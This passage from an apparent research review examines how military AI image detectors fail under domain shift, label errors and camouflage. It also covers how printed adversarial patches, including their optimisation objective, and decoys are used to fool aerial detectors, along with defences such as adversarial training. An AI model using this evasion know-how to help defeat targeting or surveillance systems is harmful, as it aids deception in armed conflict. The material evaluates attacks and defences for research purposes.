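Later models improved, but their success rate still fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that both the objects and the background were different there. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributed to the drop. This matters because developers could address the background with pictures of jungle, but would need labeled examples of any new kinds of object.

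The background matters because training reinforces any pattern that helps the model match the labels. If people in the training video nearly always appear as dark shapes on pale, dusty ground, the model may rely on that contrast. This works well in Afghanistan, but the contrast may be absent under trees, where a person can be lighter than the surroundings or partly covered by leaves.

A test can hide this weakness if it uses the same kinds of scenes as the training data. Overall accuracy is the average accuracy across kinds of scenes, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a detector is right 90 percent of the time over desert and 30 percent over jungle. It scores 87 percent on a test set that is 95 percent desert and 5 percent jungle, but only 33 percent in an operation where those proportions are reversed.

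In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. A detector that labels both as "tank" may identify the vehicle type correctly but give a commander a false count of the tanks that can still fight. Fixing this requires training images of destroyed tanks, which are hard to collect before a war starts.

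Nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews by one reporter, Manson. A review in Lawfare raises the possibility that she sometimes received a curated view of Maven, since leaders of military projects usually try to control information about them. The failures are probably real, because officials had little to gain by inventing them. But the same officials had an interest in describing how they overcame the failures, so their accounts of the recovery deserve more caution.

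### Public measurements of domain shift

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory used public data to measure how much accuracy vehicle detectors lose in a region they were not trained on. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues marked the positions of cars in aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and of Utah. They trained four well-known detector designs on the New Zealand photographs and tested them on the Utah ones. They counted a detection as correct if its centre was within about 1.5 metres of the car's centre.

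The team scored the detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall in one number. To calculate it, testers lower the confidence threshold step by step, record the precision at each level of recall, and average the results. A detector scores 100 percent if it finds every car and gives each one a higher confidence score than any false alarm.

Detectors trained on data from New Zealand scored between 53 and 63 percent in Utah. The same designs scored at least 25.7 percent higher when trained on data from Utah. The paper's other comparisons use "percent" to mean percentage points. If this one does too, the Utah-trained detectors all scored about 79 percent or more.

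Both sets of photographs have a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel, and the targets in both are ordinary cars and pickups. The Utah photographs show more sand, rock and off-road vehicles, while most of the New Zealand cars are on town roads. These differences were enough to cause a large loss of accuracy. In a war, the sensor and the type of vehicle may also change and the enemy may use camouflage, so the loss could well be greater.

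Training on images from a wider area can help a model work in new places, but it does not guarantee accuracy everywhere. *FOTBCD* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting new and demolished buildings across France. Researchers scored models from 0 to 1 on how closely the changed areas they marked overlapped with the true ones. Models trained on two older datasets, each covering a limited area, scored only 0.30 and 0.34 on the French images. A model trained on the French images scored 0.70 on one of the older datasets, about twice what the model trained on that dataset had scored on the French images, but only 0.30 on the other.

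The loss of accuracy can also depend on the task. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), a team moved a model to a new satellite, Kanyini, whose sensor differed from the ones that took the training images. The model became much worse at detecting clouds but slightly better at detecting floods. A model that still finds ships after a change of sensor may therefore no longer find vehicles.

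Most studies of detectors in new conditions report a single average-precision score, according to the review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). That score does not show whether a detector missed objects, misnamed them or drew boxes around them in the wrong place. Researchers seldom report calibration either, so published tests could fail to reveal the kind of overconfidence that General Simpson described.

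### Defects in labels and images

A training set can have several kinds of defect even if no enemy tampers with it, and missing labels are easy to overlook. If a labeller does not notice a tank under a tree, the training software treats that part of the image as background and penalises the model for marking the tank. People are most likely to miss partly hidden vehicles, so missing labels tend to teach a detector to ignore well-concealed targets.

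Label errors also distort tests. If 5 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector scores only 95 percent. But if the same labellers made a consistent mistake in both the training and test sets, a detector that learned the mistake scores too high, because repeating it counts as correct. Testers can find such errors only by checking labels against independent evidence, such as records of which vehicles were on a training ground when the data was collected.

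Labelling errors affect rare classes most. Suppose a training set has 9,900 trucks and 100 launchers, and labellers get every launcher right but mark 1 percent of the trucks as launchers. The model then learns the launcher class from 100 real launchers and 99 trucks, even though 99 percent of all the labels are correct.

A high overall score can also hide failure on rare objects. Fang and colleagues divided their photographs into small squares, and only 1,510 of the 270,557 test squares from Utah contain a car. A program that labeled every square "no car" would be 99.4 percent accurate but never find one. Precision and recall for each class are therefore more useful than accuracy across a whole test.

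Unrepresentative backgrounds in training images can lead a model to recognise the place instead of the object. Radar images are prone to this because different kinds of ground reflect radio waves differently, which produces different textures in the image. A well-known example is MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles that American researchers gathered in the 1990s. The team imaged many of the vehicle types at only one or a few spots, so a model can score well by learning the ground around each type, and then fail when the vehicles are somewhere else. Testers can check for this by blanking out the vehicle in each image. If the model still identifies the type more often than chance, it is using the background.

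Near-duplicate images similarly inflate test scores. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the test partly measures memorisation. The overlap can be large. Fang and colleagues sampled about 2.7 million squares, each 14 metres wide, from 160 square kilometres of the Utah photographs, so each spot appears in about three squares if they sampled evenly. If they had put a random 80 percent of the squares into the training set, roughly nine in ten test cars would also have appeared in a training image. They avoided this by reserving one of their seven Utah areas for testing.

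Some useful data no longer exists. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it discovered that the Navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. After some resistance, the Navy agreed to provide the data. The team also added hundreds of thousands of inputs from other sources, including port cameras, buoys and warships. These inputs can show many kinds of vessel and sea conditions, but they cannot fully replace the lost recordings because a port camera, for example, views a ship from a different angle and distance than an aircraft does.

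The team had a related problem with drone video. Several years of old footage was stored in cupboards, but the team could not make it work with current systems. In the team's view, much of its early achievement was persuading other parts of the military to let it collect new video as they recorded it.

### Synthetic images

When real images are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. Fang and colleagues used this method to reduce the loss of accuracy between New Zealand and Utah. They started with fully labelled pictures from New Zealand and pictures from Utah labelled only as containing a car or not. They adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to both places and used it to generate artificial pictures of Utah.

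The artificial pictures of Utah still needed labels showing where the cars were. As the generator makes a picture, it computes maps of how strongly each part of the image relates to each word in its instructions, and the map for "car" is brightest where the cars are. The researchers trained a detector to read these maps on New Zealand scenes, then used it to locate the cars in the artificial pictures. Finally, they trained a new detector on these labeled pictures and tested it on real photographs of Utah.

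| Detector design | New Zealand images only | Synthetic Utah images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1% | 69.3% | 16.2 |
| ViTDet | 55.7% | 72.0% | 16.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9% | 75.4% | 12.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2% | 68.8% | 5.6 |

All four detector designs improved with synthetic images, but none matched a detector trained on real, fully labelled images of Utah. If the original gap was at least 25.7 points, synthetic images closed at most 63 percent of it for ViTDet and at most 22 percent for YOLOv5.

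The method also needs real images from the new area and people to label which ones contain a vehicle. This is much faster than drawing boxes around vehicles, but a force can't do it for a place it has not yet photographed. The labels seem to be important, because Fang and colleagues tried five existing methods that adapt a detector using only unlabelled images, and in the move from New Zealand to Utah all five scored lower than the unadapted detector of the same design. The team was comparing these methods with its own, so an independent repeat would be useful.

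The generator works on small squares and has difficulty with vehicles parked close together, which would be a handicap with a military convoy. Image generators also invent details. Nias and colleagues shrank pictures of ships to simulate distance and had generators fill in the surrounding sea. Some of the resulting images had distorted hulls or ships that merged with the water. A detector trained on such images may learn features that no real ship has. The team did not train a detector on them, so it did not measure how much harm this would do.

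Synthetic images may be more dependable for testing than for training. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather and a detector for each. Testers can change the weather in a simulation and leave everything else the same, which is impossible in real footage. They still need real images to confirm that a detector responds to simulated snow as it does to real snow.

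### Large pretrained models

Another option is to start with a model already trained on a large, varied set of images, usually from the internet. Such a model may need few or no new labels. Early results on aerial images were poor. Fang and colleagues tested three pretrained detectors that search for whatever object the user names, and they scored between 9 and 18 percent in Utah. The team also tested six general models that accept images, including two versions of Google's Gemini, on locating cars. At most about 9 percent of any model's reports were correct. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

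In a more recent test, published in September 2026, Alblas and colleagues used a pretrained model to identify the function of vehicles in 289 pictures from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model had no additional training. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third. The researchers attribute the differences to video quality.

The two high scores are impressive for a model that needed no new labels, but the task was easier than detection. The researchers had already found the vehicles and cropped them out of the frames, so the model could not miss one or raise a false alarm over empty ground. The videos were also on YouTube, and the model's original training data may have included images from them. The score of 45 percent shows that broad training did not make the model reliable in all conditions. Few of the images used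 to train such models are military, and those are mostly clear photographs with the vehicle in the centre.

Pretrained models may also help developers find out which data they lack. The TNO team used one to group test images by their surroundings and another to describe each group in words. A developer could then learn, for example, that a classifier fails mostly on vehicles behind trees, and collect more such images. The method identified artificial rain and other disturbances that the team had added to photographs of dogs. With military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the team concluded that the method was not ready to replace human inspection.

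### Retraining in the field

After Maven's algorithms lost accuracy in Ukraine, its developers collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the algorithms. Detection scores had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent. Manson reports that they began to rise after the retraining, but she does not give the level they reached.

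She stresses that this took time. The United States was supporting Ukraine but was not under attack itself, so its developers could improve the models in safety. A force in the opening days of its own war would have to rely on the models it already had. Whitty warns that updating models may be difficult at the pace of battlefield operations, and recommends comparing every retrained model with its predecessor. A model can get worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. For example, a model retrained on snow may do worse on bare ground when the snow melts in spring.

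The choice of new training images can also preserve a model's weaknesses. The easiest source is the detections that analysts have already accepted or rejected. Training on these labels reduces false alarms, but they include none of the vehicles the model missed. To improve recall, people have to search some of the imagery without the model's help and label what they find.

To prepare for a conflict with China, American forces began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. They eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. Some of the remaining problems come from the sensor. On an uncrewed boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can be enough to interrupt tracking, and adding a second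 lens may help more than collecting another thousand labelled images of ships.

### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine has collected more combat footage than any exercise could produce. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters that it had two million hours of footage by December 2024. The footage shows real vehicles under camouflage, in snow and after damage, the conditions in which Maven's models failed.

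Most of this video still needs labels before it can be used to train a detector by supervised learning. At three minutes per image, labelling one frame from each hour would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of work for one person. Labelling more frames from the same hour would often add little, because many would show the same vehicle from nearly the same position. The number of different vehicles, places and seasons in the footage is therefore a better guide to its value than the number of hours.

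If Ukraine shares such footage, its allies can train models on Russian equipment without first having to collect footage in a war of their own. The footage will help most with drones that carry similar cameras and fly at similar heights over similar terrain. In a satellite image, taken from hundreds of kilometres above, the same tank is only a few dozen pixels. Footage from the Ukrainian front would be of little direct use for a war at sea around Taiwan, where both the targets and the background would be different.

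## Can printed patterns hide vehicles from aerial detectors?

Detectors can fail by accident in snow or jungle, but an opponent can also look for such failures on purpose. The most studied method is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a model miss or mislabel an object. Unlike a camouflage net, a patch works only on the model, so an analyst looking at the same image would see a car with a colourful poster on its roof. Patches often work very well when researchers paste them into existing images, but tests with printed patches photographed from above have given conflicting results.

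### How a patch works

An attacker computes a patch by keeping the trained model fixed and using software to adjust the pattern until the model's score for the vehicle falls. The usual target is the objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used an objective that many later studies share in some form. In simplified notation, the software looks for the pattern *P* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

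*L*(*P*) = E[ *S*(*x*, *t*(*P*)) ] + *a* · *N*(*P*) + *b* · *V*(*P*)

Here *x* is a picture of a scene with a vehicle in it, and *t* is a random change to the pattern's size, angle, brightness or contrast, which imitates how its appearance varies in real photographs. *S* is the highest objectness score the detector gives after the software places the changed pattern in the picture. E is the average over many pictures and random changes. *N* measures how far the pattern's colours are from colours a printer can reproduce, and *V* measures how abruptly neighbouring points differ, since fine, jagged detail rarely survives printing and photography. The numbers *a* and *b* weight these two penalties.

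Averaging the score across views makes the pattern useful outside a computer. Suppose one pattern lowers a car's score from 0.9 to 0.1 in one view but has no effect in three others, for an average of 0.7. A second pattern lowers the score to 0.45 in all four views. The software will choose the second pattern because its average is lower. If the detector discards scores below 0.5, that pattern also hides the car in every view.

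A printed pattern can lower a detector's score for a vehicle without hiding it. In one of Du's examples, a pattern reduced a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288, well below a threshold of 0.5. If the pattern had reduced the score by only a quarter, to 0.69, the detector would still have reported the car.

The attacker also needs a model to compute the pattern against. In a white-box attack, this is the opponent's model. In a black-box attack, the attacker uses a substitute and hopes the pattern transfers, meaning it also works on the opponent's model.

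### Why the view from above is harder

Early demonstrations of printed patches mostly used cameras a few metres from faces, road signs or pedestrians. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured what changes when the camera points down from the air.

One limit is the range of colours a printer can produce. The team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found them 46 percent less vivid on average than on screen. This mattered less than expected. Restricting the software to colours the printer could produce made the pattern weaker against some models and stronger against others.

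Vehicles also have little flat surface. Software can paste a pattern across the image of a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but nobody could attach a printed sheet across all three. A real patch has to fit on one panel, usually a metre or two across.

At a distance, the camera loses most of the pattern's detail because it blends everything within one pixel into a single colour. A two-metre patch is about 36 pixels wide in an image where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, but about seven pixels wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. At that size, the whole pattern is reduced to fewer than 50 coloured squares.

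Shrestha and colleagues tested how camera height affects a patch's ability to hide vehicles in a simulated city. They used a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. With the camera almost directly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, the patch hid 69 percent of the vehicles that the model found without it. The share fell to 18 percent between 30 and 40 metres and to 4 percent above 50 metres. Averaged over all heights, the share fell from 29 percent when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero when it was more than 60 degrees off. Each height band contained only 55 to 68 views, but the decline with height is too steep to be chance.

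A patch that has to work on many vehicles is also weaker than one made for a single picture. With no printing limits, a pattern fitted to one picture made the segmentation model lose 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A general-purpose pattern made it lose 6.5 percent. Published pictures in which a small patch makes a whole vehicle vanish may therefore show patches made for those specific pictures. An attacker in the field cannot make such a patch, because the attacker does not have the opponent's photograph in advance.

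### Outdoor trials with real vehicles

Du and colleagues, an Australian team, carried out one of the first outdoor tests. They fixed printed patterns to the roofs of three cars or laid them on the ground around the cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used public design, which they had trained on overhead pictures of cars. They computed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector.

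In digital tests on the street pictures, a pattern around the car reduced the detector's score by 81 percent on average, and one on the roof reduced it by 71 percent. In outdoor tests in the street, roof patterns worked better, reducing the score by 66 to 80 percent. Patterns around the car reduced it by 57 percent for one car and 25 percent for another. In the car park, where the team tested only roof patterns, the reductions ranged from 25 to 79 percent.

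Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also found that patterns around the car worked better than roof patterns in digital tests with a similar detector, reducing its score by 85.51 percent compared with 72.59 percent. They attribute the opposite result outdoors to alignment, because a small error in placing strips on the ground changes their position relative to the car, while a roof pattern moves with it. However, their outdoor figures are Du's. They credit the earlier study in their table, and the scores and numbers of video frames are identical, so the two papers provide only one outdoor trial.

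The reversal also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee report average precision as well as the score, and the roof pattern was already slightly better on average precision in the digital test. It reduced average precision from 56 percent to 6.0 percent, while the pattern around the car reduced it to 7.5 percent.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), mostly from RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, were much more sceptical. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they call the printed patches they tested "entirely ineffective". They had a drone follow a Jeep around a desert property in California, mostly from about 120 metres up, and ran the footage through four versions of a well-known detector, including versions for which a given patch had not been computed.

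*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes the Jeep trial in more detail and is a little less absolute. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection rates to nearly zero. Outdoors, they had some effect at low altitude but stopped working above about 30 metres, where the camera could no longer distinguish the pattern. Even at 30 metres, detectors in the example pictures marked the Jeep as two objects instead of one, an error that would hardly hide it from an analyst checking the boxes.

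Height alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Du's patterns worked from 40 and 60 metres. The lens matters too, since it determines how many pixels the pattern fills. A more important difference may be that Du's team computed its street patterns from 780 photographs of the same street, taken from the same building. The RAND team used public collections of aerial and satellite images and then tested the patches in a desert, and this kind of domain shift can weaken an attack as well as a detector.

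Neither trial settles whether printed patterns can hide vehicles from aerial detectors. Du's trial included three cars in two places. Hartnett and colleagues warn that some of their evaluation was qualitative and that they tried only a few of the possible settings. Their detectors were also poorly suited to the site, and one often classified the Jeep as a building.

### How much any object on the roof would hide

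A printed patch covers part of the vehicle, so some of its effect may come from the covering rather than the computed pattern. Researchers can measure this with a control, an ordinary design of the same size in the same place. The pattern's net effect is the patch's success rate minus the control's.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced average precision from 56 to 20 percent, and the computed pattern reduced it to 6 percent. The random pattern therefore produced nearly three quarters of the drop that the computed one did. The computed pattern had a clearer advantage in the detector's scores, which it reduced by 73 percent, compared with 29 percent for the random one.

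Du's team did not print any random patterns for its outdoor trial, so it is uncertain how much the computed pattern contributed there. In the street, the roof patterns lowered scores by 66 to 80 percent, far more than the 29 percent reduction from random patterns in the digital test, so the computed pattern probably did matter. The car park evidence is weaker. Random patterns had lowered scores there by 51 percent digitally, and the printed patches exceeded that on only one of three cars, with reductions of 25, 49 and 79 percent.

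In a simulation, Shrestha and colleagues tested patches on 2,534 views of three vehicles and reported a control for every success rate. They counted a success when a detector found the vehicle without the patch but missed it with the patch. Across four detectors, the patches succeeded in 3 to 7 percent of cases and the controls in 1 to 5 percent. The largest difference between patch and control in the main comparison was 2.6 percentage points. The difference was no more than 1.9 points even for a detector the team had used to compute the patch.

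This attack was much more constrained than those in the other two studies, which may explain why it did not match their large digital effects. One pattern had to work on every vehicle and at every height, use printable colours and resemble an ordinary cargo marking, whereas Du's patterns had to work only at a single site. The success measure was also stricter, because a patch that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as a failure when the threshold is 0.5.

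The same patches worked better against some segmentation models. The highest net effect was 0.596, although that model found only 27 percent of the vehicles even without a patch. The choice of control can also considerably change how effective a patch appears. On another segmentation model, the computed patch hid 12.7 percent of vehicles, the unoptimised cargo marking 0.1 percent, and a plain grey square of the same size 8.2 percent, so the benefit of computing the pattern looks much smaller when the grey square is the control.

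### What 21 failed attempts can rule out

Shrestha and colleagues also tested printed decals, but on two die-cast model vehicles rather than full-size ones. They scaled down the decals and the camera distance to match, so each model filled as much of the picture as a real vehicle would from the air. They photographed each model with and without the decal. The detector found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs taken within the simulated range of heights.

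The true success rate could be above zero even though all 21 attempts failed, so the team reports an upper bound of 0.133 with 95 percent confidence. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is 0.133 and smaller when *p* is higher.

The corresponding rate in the simulation was 0.121, just below that bound. If the printed decals worked 12.1 percent of the time, 21 straight failures would still occur in about 7 percent of such experiments. The test therefore could not distinguish decals that never work from decals that work as often as they did in the simulation. Three more failures would have excluded 0.121, because the chance of 24 in a row at that rate is 4.5 percent.

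The upper bound is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and photographs from the same position are likely to succeed or fail together. If each position counts as a single attempt, the upper bound rises to 0.35.

The team recorded one success, in which the decal reduced a vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356. They left this case out of the calculation because the camera was closer than the simulated range. The result fits both the simulation and the Jeep trial, in which patches worked best at short range.

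Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Hartnett's team and by Woo and Lee, as independent support for a gap between digital and physical results. Only the study by Hartnett's team is independent evidence from the field. Woo and Lee's outdoor numbers come from Du's trial, which found that printed patches did work.

### Training a detector to resist patches

The standard defence is adversarial training. Developers compute patches that fool their own detector, add the patched images to the training set with correct labels, and retrain. They then repeat the process against the retrained detector. The goal is to find the model with the smallest loss under the most damaging patch, which means solving one optimisation problem inside another.

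A related RAND experiment shows that retraining can work well against a known trick. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, small metal shapes that produce bright spots in radar images, on top of military vehicles. The reflectors cut a detector's average precision from 57 to 32 percent, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its precision back to 56 percent. They tested one kind of reflector, placed at the centre of the vehicle, and an opponent could switch to something else.

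Full adversarial training usually needs many labelled images, which military developers often lack. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found it unstable with only 780 training pictures, from the same side street that Du's team used. Their alternative, also called ARMOR, has three phases. They first train the detector on ordinary pictures of the site. They then black out everything outside the labelled boxes and place random patterns on the cars, so the model has to recognise cars from their own features despite a patch. This makes the detector resistant to patches, but it also starts to report background areas as cars because they are not black. Last, they mix the original pictures back in, which removes most of those false alarms.

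The team tested ARMOR with printed patches on the roofs of real cars rather than in rendered images. The test used Du's street set-up, but the paper does not specify whether the video was new. A second test, of motion blur, used three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors because driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous. The table gives the detectors' average confidence that a car was present.

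| Test | Undefended | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

In the street, ARMOR kept average confidence well above 0.5 with little downside. Under motion blur it still resisted the patch best, but confidence on cars without patches dropped to 0.65, far below the other two detectors. The researchers suspect that ARMOR relies so heavily on the car's appearance that it performs worse when blur changes that appearance.

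ARMOR's lower confidence on unpatched vehicles matters because most vehicles probably will not carry patches. Based on the table, ARMOR's average confidence in the street is higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning only if more than about 10 percent of cars have patches. With motion blur, the share would have to exceed 45 percent. Average confidence is only a rough guide to how many vehicles a detector misses, but the comparison suggests that a force should not use such a defence everywhere by default.

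The printed patches also came from an attacker who did not know about the defence. In digital tests, Wang and colleagues let the attacker compute patches against ARMOR itself. The detector's average confidence then ranged from 0.48, just below the usual threshold, to 0.66, depending on the attack method. The other defences did much worse, at 0.14 to 0.30.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold may be a simpler remedy for some attacks. In the digital tests, the ordinary fine-tuned detector's average confidence fell to 0.36 under the patch made for the original model, but its average precision stayed at 0.99, which means it still ranked almost all the cars above everything else in the picture. With a lower threshold, its users would have recovered most of the hidden cars with few false alarms. This may not hold in open country, where vehicles are rare, but a large drop in confidence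 can exaggerate the harm done by a patch.

### Attacking an unknown model

A force at war would seldom have its opponent's detector to test against. The four tests with printed patterns differ greatly in what the attacker knew:

| Test | Vehicles | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three cars, from 40 and 60 metres | The detector and pictures of the site | Roof patches cut the score to 0.20–0.75 of normal |
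| Hartnett and colleagues | One Jeep, mostly from 120 metres | The detector in some tests, but no pictures of the site | Little or no effect |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models, at scaled distances | The detector | No successes in 21 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Cars in Du's street | The public starting model and pictures of the site | Confidence of 0.38 after fine-tuning, 0.75 with ARMOR |

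The clearest successes came when the attacker had pictures of the site and either the detector or the model it was built from. In the last row, developers had fine-tuned a public model on local pictures, but a patch computed for the original model still brought the fine-tuned detector's confidence below 0.5. This could matter for armed forces that adapt public models, because fine-tuning may leave the original weakness in place.

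Switching to a detector with a different design gives more protection against a patch. Wang and colleagues also tested their YOLOv3 patch digitally on YOLOv11n, a newer and much smaller detector. After both detectors had ordinary fine-tuning, the patch lowered YOLOv11n's confidence from 0.66 to 0.55 and YOLOv3's from 0.96 to 0.36. Some of YOLOv11n's drop may come simply from covering the vehicle's roof.

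Some evidence suggests that an attacker's ignorance of the model matters less. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple model that sorts small pictures into ten classes, and varied how much the attacker knew. The model's accuracy fell from 73 to 8 percent when the attacker had the model itself, and to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. But the attack altered every pixel of a digital image, which someone hiding a real vehicle cannot do. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that patterns placed around a target to fool one aerial detector also work well against others. In Du's tests on a street, however, patterns around the car were less effective than those on its roof.

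Without access to the opponent's model, a crew that puts a patch on its truck also cannot check whether the detector missed it, and a conspicuous pattern may attract a human analyst's attention. Opponents may also run several models or update them often, as Maven's developers did in Ukraine, so a patch that works one week may fail the next. Ordinary camouflage does not depend on knowing the opponent's model, and it can deceive people as well as software.

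Video also helps the detector by giving it many chances to find a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames would still let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames per second. This assumes that failures are spread evenly over time, but a patch that works from one angle may keep working until the aircraft moves. A system that accepted a vehicle detected in only one frame in a hundred would also accept many false alarms.

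A patch is therefore a poor substitute for a net or a shed when a force does not know the enemy's model, and it is least likely to work against satellites and high-flying aircraft. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that if an attacker can get into the opponent's network, cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than computed patterns.

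Patches are a more realistic threat to small drones that fly low and use a public model. All of these tests used public detectors, and YOLOv3 dates from 2018, so the success rates may not apply to current military systems. A force that relies on detectors can reduce the risk by keeping its models and training images secret, running models suited to different scales, and comparing camera images with radar. Zhang and colleagues also recommend support teams to respond quickly to attacks, but these teams can retrain a model against a new pattern only after someone has noticed it in the imagery.

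## How well do decoys and false signals deceive AI-assisted sensing?

Camouflage, decoys and false signals have an advantage over printed patches because a crew that covers its truck with branches does not need to know which detector the enemy uses. Most of these older methods are also cheap.

Decoys lower a detector's precision by adding false objects that look real, whereas camouflage lowers its recall by hiding real ones. If a district holds 40 launchers and 40 good copies, a detector that marks everything shaped like a launcher has perfect recall, but half of its reports are wrong. Retraining may not help, because the detector has recognised the shape correctly and the image may contain nothing that distinguishes a copy from a real launcher.

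### Camouflage

Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, estimates that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front, and he attributes this to camouflage. He told Air Force Times that it is effective in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. He offered no test data for his estimate, but it is credible partly because a drone maker has little reason to understate what such software can do.

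Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, ran a controlled test of how camouflage affects detection. The team, mostly from the Dutch institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage. Multispectral camouflage is designed to hide vehicles from infrared and other sensors as well as the eye. The table gives mean average precision, which averages the detector's score over vehicle types and over several rules for how closely the boxes it draws must match the true ones.

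| Training photographs | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars on some | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With AI-painted camouflage on some | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's score by almost 30 points. The researchers recovered 13 of them by using an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto copies of the training photographs, and the detector did no worse on uncamouflaged vehicles. Putting black bars across the photographs instead recovered about six points, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Neither method helped with multispectral camouflage, which the editing model did not reproduce well until the researchers gave it 14 pairs of examples.

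The photographs were close-ups from ground level, and the vehicles were usually easy to see. The detector mostly had trouble telling apart similar types, such as two tanks with similar outlines. From the air, foliage may also keep a detector from noticing a vehicle at all, which this test hardly measured.

In June 2026, Chapple's *Камуфляж «зебри»* ("Zebra camouflage") described striped Russian vehicles meant to confuse Ukrainian drones. The article quotes the view that a pattern missing from a drone's database will make the drone less effective. If so, such camouflage should lose much of its value once developers add pictures of it to the training data.

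Ukrainian developers also use AI to find camouflaged positions. *AI capable of detecting camouflaged Russian positions developed in Ukraine* (Miroshnychenko, 2025) describes Clarity, a program that flags suspicious objects in the 1,500 to 2,000 photographs a reconnaissance drone brings back from one flight. This description comes from the developer, at a trade exhibition. It does not necessarily conflict with Matviyuk's estimate, because Clarity searches high-quality still images after the drone has landed and can flag a suspicious bush without identifying what is under it, while an attack drone has to recognise its target in flight.

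### Decoys in Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has launched unarmed decoy drones at Ukraine alongside its armed Shahed drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source, so a small, light drone produces nearly the same echo as a Shahed. The decoys are meant to deceive Ukrainian air-defence radar, and they succeed whenever a crew treats one as a threat. Maurin relies on press reports and published research, including reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks.

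The decoys can be worthwhile for Russia even if Ukrainian crews shoot them all down. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A crew that fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what Russia did. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, which reverses the advantage. With enough cheap interceptors, a crew can shoot at everything without having to tell decoys from armed drones.

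Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. He acknowledges that its effect on automated classifiers is his hypothesis and that he has not observed it. He founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

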